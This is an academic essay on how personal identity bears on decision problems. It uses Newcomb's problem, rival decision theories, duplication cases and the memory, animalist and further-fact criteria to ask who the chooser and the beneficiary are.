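# Personal identity in decision problems: who chooses, who benefits, and when there is no answer

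## Decision problems, persons and possible worlds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its basic tool is a table that lists what the agent can do, how things may turn out, and how good each result would be. The philosophy of personal identity is about what makes someone the same person at different times and across the different ways things might have gone. The two subjects meet because decision tables usually include a person called "I", and we assume that "I" refers to the same person wherever it occurs. In everyday choices this assumption is true and nobody notices it. In some imagined choices, such as those where one person divides into two, it is false or has no clear meaning, and the best act may then depend on which assumption replaces it.

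### Acts, states and outcomes

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the form of table that has been usual since the work of the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Each row is an act open to the agent. Each column is a state, a condition outside the agent's control that matters to the result. An act and a state together fix an outcome. The agent gives each state s a probability P(s), and gives the outcome of act a in state s a utility u(a,s), a number for how good that outcome is. The expected utility of the act is then

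U(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a,s)

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its state. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a friend offers a bet on one toss of a fair coin. After heads, the friend will hand over $30 on Friday. After tails, the bettor will hand over $20 on Friday. The bettor fills in the table tonight:

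| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | I win $30 | I lose $20 |
| Decline the bet | No change | No change |

If one dollar is worth one unit of utility, accepting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−20) = 5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the bettor should accept.

A decision table should describe each act using only what the agent knows. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a shrub and thinks of eating a berry. The berry is a blueberry, but for all this person knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. If the row were labelled "eat a blueberry", the calculation would leave out the risk of poisoning, so the label should be "eat a berry from this shrub". The same caution applies to the word "I". If someone cannot tell whether they are an original or a copy, their table should not include a row labelled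 "I, the original, accept".

States should not depend on acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she will pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when studying makes it more likely. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* separates three kinds of independence. An act and a state are logically independent if every combination of their being true or false is possible. They are probabilistically independent if learning of the act would leave the probability of the state unchanged, and causally independent if neither influences the other. The outcome of a fair coin toss is independent of a bet on it in all three ways. Problems arise when an act is evidence about a state it does not influence.

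### The same "I" in every cell

The bettor's table uses "I" for someone who decides tonight, for someone who collects $30 on Friday, and for someone who pays out $20 on Friday. It helps to have separate words for these roles. The *chooser* is the one who selects an act at the moment of decision. The *beneficiary* is the one whose gains and losses the table records. The two can be different people without any puzzle, as when a parent bets for the sake of a child. But the bettor means them to be the same, and that takes a *persisting agent*, one that exists at more than one time and counts as the same one throughout. (There is an argument that without such an agent there is no decision problem at all.)

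For a chooser who cares only about their own money, the value of accepting the bet depends on who would collect and who would pay, even if the coin and the sums of money stay the same. If somebody else would collect the $30 after heads but the chooser would pay the $20 after tails, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−20) = −10, and the chooser should decline. If instead the chooser would collect and somebody else would pay, accepting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15.

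So the table depends on two assumptions. One concerns identity over time, the relation that makes Friday's person the same as tonight's. Parfit notes in *The Unimportance of Identity* that in such cases we always ask whether two ways of referring to a person, here "the one who bets tonight" and "the one who collects on Friday", refer to the same person. The usual answers appeal to a continuous body or to links such as memory.

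The other is identity across possible worlds. A *possible world* is a complete way things could have been. Each column of the table stands for a set of them, either all the worlds where the coin lands heads or all those where it lands tails. The coin will land only once, so either Friday's winner or Friday's loser will never exist as described, yet the chooser has to weigh both tonight as "me". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* treats this as a separate topic from identity over time. The separation is justified because memories and a living body may connect tonight's bettor to the winner, but nothing similar connects the winner to the loser, who at most share a past.

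In both questions "the same" means *numerical* identity, being one and the same thing. *Qualitative* identity is being exactly alike. Parfit's example is a pair of white billiard balls, which are qualitatively but not numerically identical. If someone paints one red, it is no longer like it was, but it is still the same ball. Likeness comes in degrees (two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane), while numerical identity is the relation everything has to itself and to nothing else. It obeys Leibniz's Law: if x is y, then everything true of x is true of y.

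Leibniz's Law, the principle that identical things share all their properties, allows the same bettor to be $30 richer after heads and poorer after tails, just as one ball can be white on Monday and red on Tuesday. But the law does require descriptions of a persisting agent to specify a time and a possible world. Similarity alone does not determine who the beneficiary is. If a stranger who looks and thinks exactly like the bettor collects the $30, the bettor would ordinarily say that they had won nothing.

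Savage wanted the description of an outcome to include "everything that might happen to the person" (quoted in Thoma). The phrase assumes that each cell contains exactly one candidate for being that person.

### Four decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Rival decision theories mostly agree about how to value outcomes but disagree about which probabilities to weight them by. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) names evidential and causal decision theory as the two most influential. Updateless decision theory goes back to a proposal by Dai (2009) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the functional theory in *Functional Decision Theory*.

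- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn of. In the formula, P(s) becomes P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act.
- *Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best effects. It holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, so a state that lies in the past keeps the same probability whichever act the agent considers.
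- *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) tells the agent to choose a *policy*, a rule saying what to do after each possible observation, by asking which policy looks best from before any observation came in. The agent then keeps to that policy, even where the observation makes a different act look better.
- *Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and tells the agent to choose the output with the best results. It assumes that anything else which computes or accurately models the same function, such as a copy of the agent or a good predictor, would vary with that output.

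Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, shows how they differ. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and gone. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

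| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT treats taking one box as strong evidence that the box is full. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

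An agent who follows CDT assigns some probability p to the $1,000,000 being in the box, and p is the same for both acts because neither can change what is already inside. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

UDT and FDT recommend taking one box. In this problem the agent sees nothing beforehand that bears on the prediction, so the only policies to compare are "take one" and "take both". UDT evaluates them from the standpoint before the prediction was made, where their expected values are $990,000 and $11,000. FDT gives the same figures because the predictor has in effect run a model of the agent's decision function.

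Newcomb's problem distinguishes UDT and FDT from EDT only if the agent can see inside the boxes. If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, taking one box is no longer evidence about what they contain, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both. UDT and FDT still recommend taking one, because agents with that policy are the ones who usually find the box full. The difference between UDT and FDT is subtler. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, present choosing policies and tracing logical consequences as two separate insights. "Updateless" refers to the point of view from which the agent evaluates its options, and "functional" refers to what the agent treats as depending on its decision. Most versions of either theory, including Dai's original proposal, have both features. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision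 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, even define FDT so that it ignores observations, and they attribute its choice with the transparent boxes to that feature alone.

Neal observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on which recommendation is right. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that someone who takes only the opaque box when it is full could have had the other $1,000 as well. Neal himself defends two-boxing in every version that could be staged with present technology.

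All four theories take the entries in the table as given and do not specify who the beneficiary is. But some depend on those entries more than others. Once an agent who follows EDT or CDT has seen that the coin landed tails, the heads worlds have probability zero, and it no longer matters whether the person in them is really "me". Under UDT those worlds keep their original weight, so an updateless agent who acts for their own benefit needs an answer to the question about identity across worlds even after learning which world is actual.

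### Hard, underspecified and inconsistent problems

A decision problem can resist solution for quite different reasons.

A decision problem may have an answer that is hard to find. For example, there is a shortest route for a van with forty deliveries, but finding it takes a great deal of work.

A question may be *underspecified*. For example, "Is it cheaper to post my cousin's present or to take it round?" has no answer if the speaker has one cousin next door and another abroad and has not said which one they mean.

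A decision problem may also be *inconsistent*. For example, nobody can work out the best way to plan every detail of a party that will completely surprise the planner.

A problem can be fully specified even when the agent is uncertain. The bettor does not know how the coin will land, but the probabilities are part of the problem. Authors use "underspecified" for several kinds of gap. Thoma applies it to a table about living on a boat for a year, which mentions storm damage but leaves out money, although the agent cares about money too. Neal reports an argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi that Newcomb's problem has a gap, because "the predictor is usually right" can mean two things. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always expects two-boxing is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. EDT would then recommend taking both. To remove the ambiguity, Neal stipulates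 that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

In the narrower sense that matters for personal identity, a problem is underspecified when its description leaves open whose payoffs count and the answer depends on how this is settled. The second condition excludes omissions that don't affect the answer, since these are harmless. Neal removes most of this ambiguity from the standard Newcomb problem by requiring that participants care only about the money they themselves obtain in a single round, and not about the predictor's wealth or other participants' winnings.

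One of Neal's own cases also separates the person who chooses from the person who benefits. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the participant cannot tell whether they are the person in the room or the simulation. Neal concludes that even CDT then recommends taking one box, because the simulated choice causes the contents of the box. But the simulated chooser never collects any money. The conclusion follows if that chooser counts the gains of the person in the room as their own. If each cares only about what they receive, one-boxing gains the simulated chooser nothing and costs the person in the room $1,000, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

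A decision problem is inconsistent if its description cannot be true of an agent who decides in the way supposed. Neal mentions the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that no conceivable situation fits everything people intend by the standard Newcomb problem, and responds by describing situations in which a predictor could do moderately well using statistics about groups of people. Inconsistency is easier to see when the boxes are transparent. An agent might be set on taking both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is missing. This agent will do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, so a description that includes a correct prediction cannot be true of this agent. The same description can be true of someone who always takes one box.

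Sometimes rewording a problem is enough to make it consistent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. She forecasts that the contrary agent would take both, leaves the second box empty, and is right. Restoring consistency here required changing what the predictor predicts, which makes it a different problem, whereas a missing detail can simply be added to the original.

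## Does a decision problem need a persisting agent?

A bet that pays out on Friday seems to make sense only for someone who will still exist on Friday. One can argue more boldly that the same holds for every choice, so that nobody faces a decision problem unless there is a fact about who lasts from the choice to its results. This argument is easy to accept because one person usually fills several roles in a decision, so it helps to separate the roles before testing it.

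### The roles in a decision

The chooser selects the act, and the beneficiary's gains and losses go into the table. Two further roles occur in some problems. A plan with later steps needs someone to carry them out, and a problem with a predictor, such as Newcomb's, includes someone whose act is predicted.

| | Chooser | Beneficiary | Who carries out later steps | The one predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
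| A parent starts saving for a child's education | The parent today | The child | The parent in later years | Nobody |
| A dying woman leaves money to a hospital | The woman | Future patients | Her executor | Nobody |
| Newcomb's problem | The person facing the boxes | The same person, a moment later | Nobody | The same person |

Even in Newcomb's problem, the person whose behavior the predictor studies need not be the person who chooses. Suppose the predictor studies a woman on Monday, and on Tuesday an exact duplicate of her faces the boxes. The duplicate thinks as she does, so the forecast should be about as accurate as it would have been for the woman herself. The predictor can succeed even though the two are numerically distinct, because the forecast relies only on their deciding alike.

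Decision theories differ on how far the chooser should take the agent who was predicted into account. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she treats the forecast as fixed whatever she does. Under functional decision theory (FDT), as *On Functional Decision Theory* describes it, she considers what would happen if each option were the right choice according to FDT. A good predictor of FDT agents would have foreseen that choice, so FDT ties her answer to the forecast even if she and the agent who was predicted are not the same person.

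### An argument from options, payoffs and plans

With the roles separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. An option is always an option for some agent.
2. A self-interested payoff is a gain or loss for some agent, and that agent must be the chooser.
3. A plan with later steps needs some agent to carry them out, and that agent must also be the chooser.
4. So if there is no fact about who this agent is, the question "What should I do?" has no answer.

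Even CDT depends on the premise about options, obvious as that premise may seem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. According to CDT, a player who wants money for herself should defect, because defecting brings her more whatever the other player does.

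This assumes that she controls one player's act. If she counted both players' acts as her own, she would have four options instead of two, and the best would be to defect while the other player cooperates. If she also counted both players' winnings as her own, mutual cooperation would be best, for a total of $6. CDT compares the effects of options that are already listed, so applying it requires a separate account of which acts belong to the chooser.

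The premise is true, but it shows only that the player needs a boundary between her acts and everybody else's at the time she chooses. A player who came into existence a minute ago and will be gone in ten minutes could have the same two options. An argument that the agent must persist therefore has to rely on the premises about payoffs and plans.

### Choosing for a future one will not see

Price (2008) takes the opposite view in *Decisions, Decisions*, writing in a section heading that decision theory "doesn't care about personal identity". He is discussing the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Some of its defenders hold that a person about to branch can be uncertain which branch they will find themselves in. Price objects that this makes rational choice depend on the chooser's survival, which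 ordinary decision theory does not require.

He starts with someone who bets in order to make a child happy at some later time. The bet shows how much the child's happiness matters to the bettor now, not how good that happiness will be for the child. He then replaces the child with a later *person-stage* (or time-slice) of the bettor, meaning the bettor as they are at one moment or over one short stretch of time. Again, the bet shows only how much the later stage's happiness matters to the bettor now. The utilities in a decision table always belong to the chooser at the time of choosing, and they can be about things other than the chooser's own future experiences.

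It follows that a chooser need not have a future at all. Price imagines a race of creatures so short-lived that every decision they make is like a deathbed decision. They prefer some futures to others, are uncertain which will come about, and can maximise expected utility like anybody else. On some views of personal identity, he adds, we are all in this position, because nobody really survives from one time to another. Decision theory would work just as well if that were true. In a footnote he writes that "the only 'I' who matters is the 'I' at the time of decision".

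He then asks what survival would add. A man must choose between options that affect a group of children. He expects to be dead by the time they feel the effects, and he cares only about their total happiness. The following figures fit the story:

| | Ann's happiness | Ben's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trip to the sea | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A trip to the zoo | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The man chooses the sea. Now he learns that he will be reincarnated as one of the children. If he expects to keep his concern for the whole group, the news changes nothing. Nor does it change anything if he expects to take on the outlook of one child, since he already knew that there would be a child with that outlook. But the news might make him care, from now on, only about the child he will become. In that case he needs a probability for being each of them. If he thinks it 90% likely that he will be Ben, the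 sea is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 and the zoo is worth 5, so he should choose the zoo. (If he thinks the two equally likely, the values are 6 and 5, and his choice stays the same. Equal probabilities always rank the options as the total does.)

Price accepts that someone could intelligibly choose in this self-regarding way, but he denies that rationality requires it. He also points out that this kind of uncertainty can arise without survival. If only one of the children will live to enjoy the outing, and the man does not know which, he needs probabilities even though none of the children is him.

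This refutes the argument in its general form, because rational choosers may have aims that do not involve themselves, and their tables for those aims have definite entries whether or not anyone persists. It does not show that identity is irrelevant to a self-interested choice. The man's 90% is the probability that Ben will be *him*. If there were no fact about which child he will become, the 90% would not be the probability of anything, and he could not fill in his table. He might decide to care instead about whichever child will have his memories. That could give him a definite answer, but he would then be choosing with a different aim.

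The premise about payoffs therefore holds for a chooser who wants a later good for themselves and will not accept a substitute. It does not cover every selfish payoff. For example, a person hardly needs a theory of survival to choose the more comfortable of two chairs to sit in for the next few seconds.

### Rationality one moment at a time

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, reaches a similar position by way of the theory of belief. He holds that two time-slices of one person stand in no special relation for the purposes of rational evaluation. They are on a par with time-slices of two different people. He does not claim that people are literally built out of slices, and his view is compatible with the rival metaphysics on which a person is wholly present at each moment. It consists of two theses:

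- *Synchronicity*: the attitudes someone ought to have at a given time do not depend directly on their attitudes at any other time.
- *Impartiality*: when someone works out what attitudes to have, beliefs about their own attitudes at other times count in the same way as beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The word "directly" matters because what a person thought yesterday can still affect what they should think today if it has left a trace in their present state of mind, such as a memory.

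The view has to explain why Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without any new evidence, looks irrational, while a conference of physicists who each hold a different interpretation does not. The contrast suggests that people owe their own past selves a consistency they do not owe to others. Hedden replies that the physicists at the conference may rationally disagree because they have different evidence. Frank's stages all have the same evidence, so they have to agree, as the physicists would if they had the same evidence too.

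This explanation relies on *Uniqueness*, his name for the principle that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. For exact degrees of belief, or *credences*, the principle requires a single correct starting function P, so that a person with total evidence E should have credence P(H | E) in each hypothesis H. Someone who meets this standard at every moment will keep the same beliefs as long as their evidence stays the same, without any rule that refers to their past beliefs. Many philosophers reject Uniqueness and think reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently.

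The main argument for time-slice rationality uses a case of double teletransportation. A machine in New York scans and vaporises the body of a woman called Pre, and at that moment produces two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre is Lefty, Righty, both or neither. After the duplication, Lefty acquires some new evidence. Hedden holds that what Lefty should believe depends on Lefty's evidence, and that we can work it out without settling who Pre became.

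The standard rule for changing one's mind has a different implication. *Conditionalization* requires that after learning E, a person's new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Here P₀ and P₁ are the credences of one person at two times. If Lefty is Pre, Pre's old credences constrain Lefty's. If Lefty is a new person, the rule leaves Lefty free to start from any reasonable credences. The metaphysics of identity would then affect what Lefty should think about the weather in Los Angeles, which is hard to believe.

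The same problem affects rules about deferring to one's future beliefs. Suppose someone tells Pre, before the scan, what Lefty and Righty will think about quantum mechanics. Whether she should take their opinions seriously depends on how well informed and sensible they will be, just as it would with a stranger. She does not need to know whether she will be either of them.

Hedden has two objections to repairing these rules by replacing identity with psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and other mental links that connects Pre to both duplicates. First, continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how a formula like conditionalization could account for that. Second, and more importantly, beliefs should be based on evidence, and the fact that some earlier person is continuous with me is not usually evidence about the question I am considering.

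He also has an argument for Synchronicity that involves no duplicates. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. At the gates, those who came by sea have their memory of the journey replaced with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who goes by the mountains is certain of her route while travelling. On arrival, her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 0.5, because she would have the same apparent memory whichever way the coin had landed. Yet she has learned nothing new about her route, so conditionalization would require her to stay certain. If being rational means believing sensibly from one's own point of view, and that point of view consists of one's present state of mind, her earlier certainty should not count.

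All this concerns belief, and Hedden expressly limits the paper to belief. The limit matters here. Suppose that Pre, before the scan, can pay $10 so that Lefty will receive $30, and that she wants money only for herself. If Lefty will be Pre she gains $20, and otherwise she loses $10. That Lefty's beliefs are easy to evaluate does nothing to settle Pre's choice. (Self-interest before such a division raises problems of its own.)

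His book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) extends the view to action. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, a critical discussion of it, reports that the book includes a counterpart of Uniqueness for preferences, on which the same evidence allows only one rational set of preferences among complete possible worlds. Lenman remarks that, in effect, each agent is to aim for the whole world to be as good as possible. On this view Pre's problem disappears, since it is no longer rational for her to care only about money for herself. That is a large assumption, and someone who thinks self-interest can be rational has no reason to grant it. Without it, time-slice rationality still treats "me" as part of the chooser's present preferences, as Price's analysis did.

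### Losing money to oneself

The premise about plans draws support from a well-known argument that a rational person must be consistent over time. Suppose someone's credence in E is 0.5 and their credence in H given E is 0.75, but if they learn E, they will adopt a credence of 0.65 in H, which violates conditionalization. Before they learn whether E is true, a bookmaker offers them Bets 1 and 2, plus one cent for accepting both. If E is true, the bookmaker then offers them Bet 3, plus another cent for accepting it.

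| | E is false | E and H are true | E is true, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3 | Not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair when it is offered. Bet 3, for instance, is worth 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0 by the later credences. The extra cent makes accepting look better than declining, so the person accepts every offer and is certain to lose $5 in return for one or two cents. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*. Defenders of conditionalization conclude that anyone who violates it is irrational.

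Hedden replies that when E is true, the case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the earlier and later selves. Each prefers to accept the bets on offer, whatever the other does, but both would be better off by their own standards if both declined. When two prisoners defect and end up worse off, we do not usually conclude that either was irrational. Concluding this about two stages of one person assumes that they must act as a unit, which is the point in dispute. One might object that prisoners do not care about each other, whereas people care about their later selves. Hedden answers that this concern should already show in the earlier self's preferences, and that the loss does not come from a lack of it. Both selves want the same person to have more money but disagree about which bets will bring it.

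Hedden bases this on the view that "ought" applies primarily to decisions, which are mental acts at a particular instant. Nobody can perform a whole sequence of acts at an instant, because later stages of the person must cooperate. So it can be true that the person ought to accept each offer when it comes and that no further rule forbids accepting them all. Lenman reports that the book treats stable intentions like a good memory, which it is fortunate to have but not irrational to lack.

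Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory restricted to single moments leaves out at least one requirement that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who decides in January to spend June in Rome need not choose between the train and the plane that day, or on any particular day soon after. If June arrives and they have never chosen, something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say at which moment. Snedegar also explores how a theory restricted to single moments might deal with this. It might, for example, criticise a person at any moment for having no disposition to fill in the plan later. That would be a criticism of a present state of mind, but it would miss someone who always has this disposition but never chooses.

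Lenman also argues that belief and action differ more generally. Belief aims at truth, and it makes some sense to ask at each moment whether a person has got things right. Practical aims are mostly about what happens over time. For example, we want negotiators to prefer peace because we want peace, and their having the right preference at each moment is not what ultimately matters. This is a good reason to doubt that the theory of action can be modelled on the theory of belief, but it does not show that the agent must persist, since Price's short-lived creatures can also want a long peace.

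### Does reasoning need a reasoner who lasts?

Hedden rejects the Dutch book argument because it presupposes that stages of one person are special. An opponent can also object that his description of Lefty presupposes that they are not. This objection is weaker for belief than for self-interest. People with opposed theories of identity can agree about what Lefty's evidence supports, so that judgement does not seem to depend on any such theory, but they will not agree about whether Lefty's $30 is a gain for Pre.

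Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants that what someone should believe at each instant depends only on their state of mind at that instant, but denies that all rational requirements must therefore be about instants. Zeno argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at each instant it occupies a space equal to itself. His mistake was to look for motion at an instant, when motion takes time. Similarly, nobody can break the police command "Don't move!" at an instant. Podgorski proposes that some rational requirements also apply over time, because they govern processes, such as reasoning, in which earlier mental states cause later ones.

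One of Podgorski's examples involves a friend, Minnie, who loves to make promises and break them, but out of superstition always keeps a promise made on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to a party. The host knows all this and begins to form a belief about whether she will come, which takes a short time. Just as he finishes forming it, he forgets the date. Given the evidence he has at that moment, he should believe that Minnie will stay away. But to reach that belief in time, he would have had to ignore excellent evidence while he was reasoning. Podgorski concludes that it is rational for him to form the belief that she will come.

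Another example compares two possible worlds. In the first, a woman acquires evidence and reasons from it to a conclusion. In the second, a different woman starts the same reasoning, but a lightning strike makes her forget it halfway through. Elsewhere in that world, lightning strikes a third woman and leaves her brain as if she had done the first half of the reasoning, and she completes the second half. The second woman's momentary states before the strike, followed by the third woman's after it, form the same series as the first woman's. But someone forms a belief in response to the evidence only in the first world.

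Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds the particular cases unconvincing but concedes that the general challenge may justify requirements on reasoning. He treats these requirements as derivative, so that a pattern of reasoning is rational only so far as it tends to help the reasoner satisfy the requirements that apply at each moment. A case in Lenman's discussion of the book tests this reply. Professor Lucky forms all her beliefs at random, and by coincidence every one of them is what her evidence supports. Random guessing does not tend to produce such beliefs, so the derivative requirement counts against her method, but only as an unreliable means to something she has fully achieved. If she still seems irrational, as she does to Lenman, then how a person arrives at a belief matters in its own right, and Podgorski has the stronger argument.

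Even so, his view does not make a persisting agent necessary. He requires a causal connection between mental states, and he explicitly allows that both duplicates may have this connection to Pre. Suppose Pre is halfway through a long multiplication when the machine scans her, and Lefty and Righty each finish it. Both have completed reasoning that began in New York, and we can check each of them for mistakes without deciding which of them, if either, is Pre. The objection does establish that a chooser cannot be a bare instant, because deliberation takes time. A chooser must include enough connected mental life to weigh one option against another, which Price's creatures could have.

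### Plans with an impersonal aim

Suppose Pre wants a clinic to open in Los Angeles and does not care who opens it. Before the scan, she can pay a deposit, which would lower her utility by 10. The clinic's opening would raise it by 100. If the deposit alone gives the clinic an even chance of opening, the expected utility of paying is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, and she should pay. This calculation does not involve a later Pre, so the argument for a persisting agent, which relies on the premise about plans, fails for a single choice of this kind.

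In a two-step version, the clinic opens only if Pre pays today and Lefty signs a lease tomorrow. If Lefty is 80% likely to sign, paying is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. It would be worth the same if an equally reliable colleague were to sign instead. So a plan with later steps seems to need someone dependable to carry them out, whether or not that person is the chooser.

But suppose Lefty, who finds paperwork tedious, is only 5% likely to sign. Paying the deposit is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so Pre should keep her money. The whole plan, "pay today and sign tomorrow", would still be worth 100 − 10 = 90. Whether Pre can choose that plan depends on whether tomorrow's signature is one of her own acts. On Hedden's account, it never is. Even someone who takes the ordinary train to Los Angeles can decide only what to do now, and must predict what they will do tomorrow as they would predict anyone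 else's behaviour. If Hedden is right, the premise about plans is false.

Others may think that a person can choose a course of action as a whole, and should not treat their own future laziness as something outside their control. For them it matters whether Lefty is Pre, although Pre wants nothing for herself. Suppose the chance of a signature is 5%. If Lefty is Pre, the plan is among her options and she should pay the deposit, but if Lefty is somebody else, she should not. Her problem then has no answer until something settles whose act the signature would be. If the chance is 80%, she should pay in either case, so she can decide even if there is no fact about whether Lefty is Pre.

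## Finding the agent at later times

Whether Lefty's signature would be Pre's own act depends on what it takes for a person to go on existing. Philosophers have given several answers, and a single choice is enough to compare them. Suppose Clara can pay $100 today so that a certain person will receive $150 next year. She wants money only for herself, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. If the recipient will be Clara, paying gains her $50. If not, it costs her $100. Where p is the probability that the recipient will be her, the expected utility of paying is

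150p − 100

so she should pay if p is greater than 2/3. Clara knows what will happen to every body and brain involved. What she needs from a theory of identity is p. In the conditions below, x is the person choosing now and y is someone who exists later.

### Memory and psychological continuity

Locke (1694), in *Of Identity and Diversity*, distinguished the same man from the same person. A man, or human being, lasts as long as one living body does, even as its particles change. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times, and it extends as far back as its consciousness of past thoughts and actions. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, the resulting being would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. Locke thought that each person's self-interest also extends only as far as their consciousness.

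Philosophers usually discuss his view as the *memory criterion*, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* doubts that he held it in quite this form:

*x now is y later if and only if y can then remember an experience that x is having now.*

Reid (1785), in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, replied with the story of a brave officer. A boy gets a beating at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the beating. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating. By the memory criterion, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general. Identity is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so the boy is the general. But the general cannot remember anything the boy experienced, so by the same criterion the boy is not the general. If the boy were deciding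 whether to save money for the general, his table would have to show the general's gain both as his own and as somebody else's.

An overlapping chain of memories avoids the contradiction, because the general remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. But nobody remembers dreamless sleep, so even a chain of memories would imply that the woman sleeping dreamlessly in Clara's bed last night was someone else. Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), also objected that consciousness of being the same person presupposes identity and therefore cannot create it. Next year's recipient may seem to remember paying the $100, but she actually remembers it only if she is the one who paid. The usual solution is to replace memory with *quasi-memory*, which is just like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's.

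Sydney Shoemaker's solution was to replace memory with a broader causal relation. Someone is psychologically *connected* with an earlier person if they are in their present mental states largely because of the states the earlier person was in. Beliefs, intentions and character count as well as memories, and many of them persist through sleep. Psychological *continuity* is a chain of such connections:

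*x now is y later if and only if y is then psychologically continuous with x, and nobody else is.*

The last clause prevents one person from being identical with two successors. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts a condition of this kind, though he denies that identity is what should matter to us. He leaves open whether the continuity must have its normal cause (the survival of enough of the brain) or can have any cause. The answer matters if a machine copies the contents of one brain into another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shoemaker thinks a person could move to a new body in this way, but Peter Unger disagrees.

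### The living organism

Eric Olson and other *animalists* hold that we are biological organisms, and most of them conclude that we last as long as organisms do:

*x now is y later if and only if y is the same living organism as x.*

This is close to Locke's account of the same man, applied to ourselves. It needs no memory or other mental link, so it allows that each of us was once an embryo.

The main argument for animalism is about who is choosing. If Clara persists through psychological continuity, she would go wherever surgeons moved her brain. The organism in her chair would stay behind with an empty head, just as it would stay behind if they moved its liver. So Clara and the organism must be two things. But the organism has a working brain and seems to think too. Two thinkers would then be considering the $100 payment, with different prospects after a brain transplant, and neither could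 tell which one she was. Defenders of psychological continuity most often reply that human organisms do not think, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls easy to say but hard to defend. Animalists also face a difficulty, because most people feel sure that they would go with their brain.

### A further fact

Butler thought it was a mistake to look for a condition for being the same person over time. He argued that we cannot usefully define equality either, yet we recognise it at once when we compare two times two with four. He accepted that a tree may be "the same" after fifty years in a loose sense, which is enough to settle who owns it, even if none of its original matter is left. But he held that persons are the same in a strict sense, which requires the same substance. In his view, if tomorrow's person were only someone similar who will take my place, I would have no more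 interest in what happens to them than in what happens to anybody else. He added that nobody in their right mind manages their health or affairs on that assumption.

On this view, identity is a further fact, over and above any physical or psychological continuity. The only condition that is always correct is trivial:

*x now is y later if and only if x and y are the same person.*

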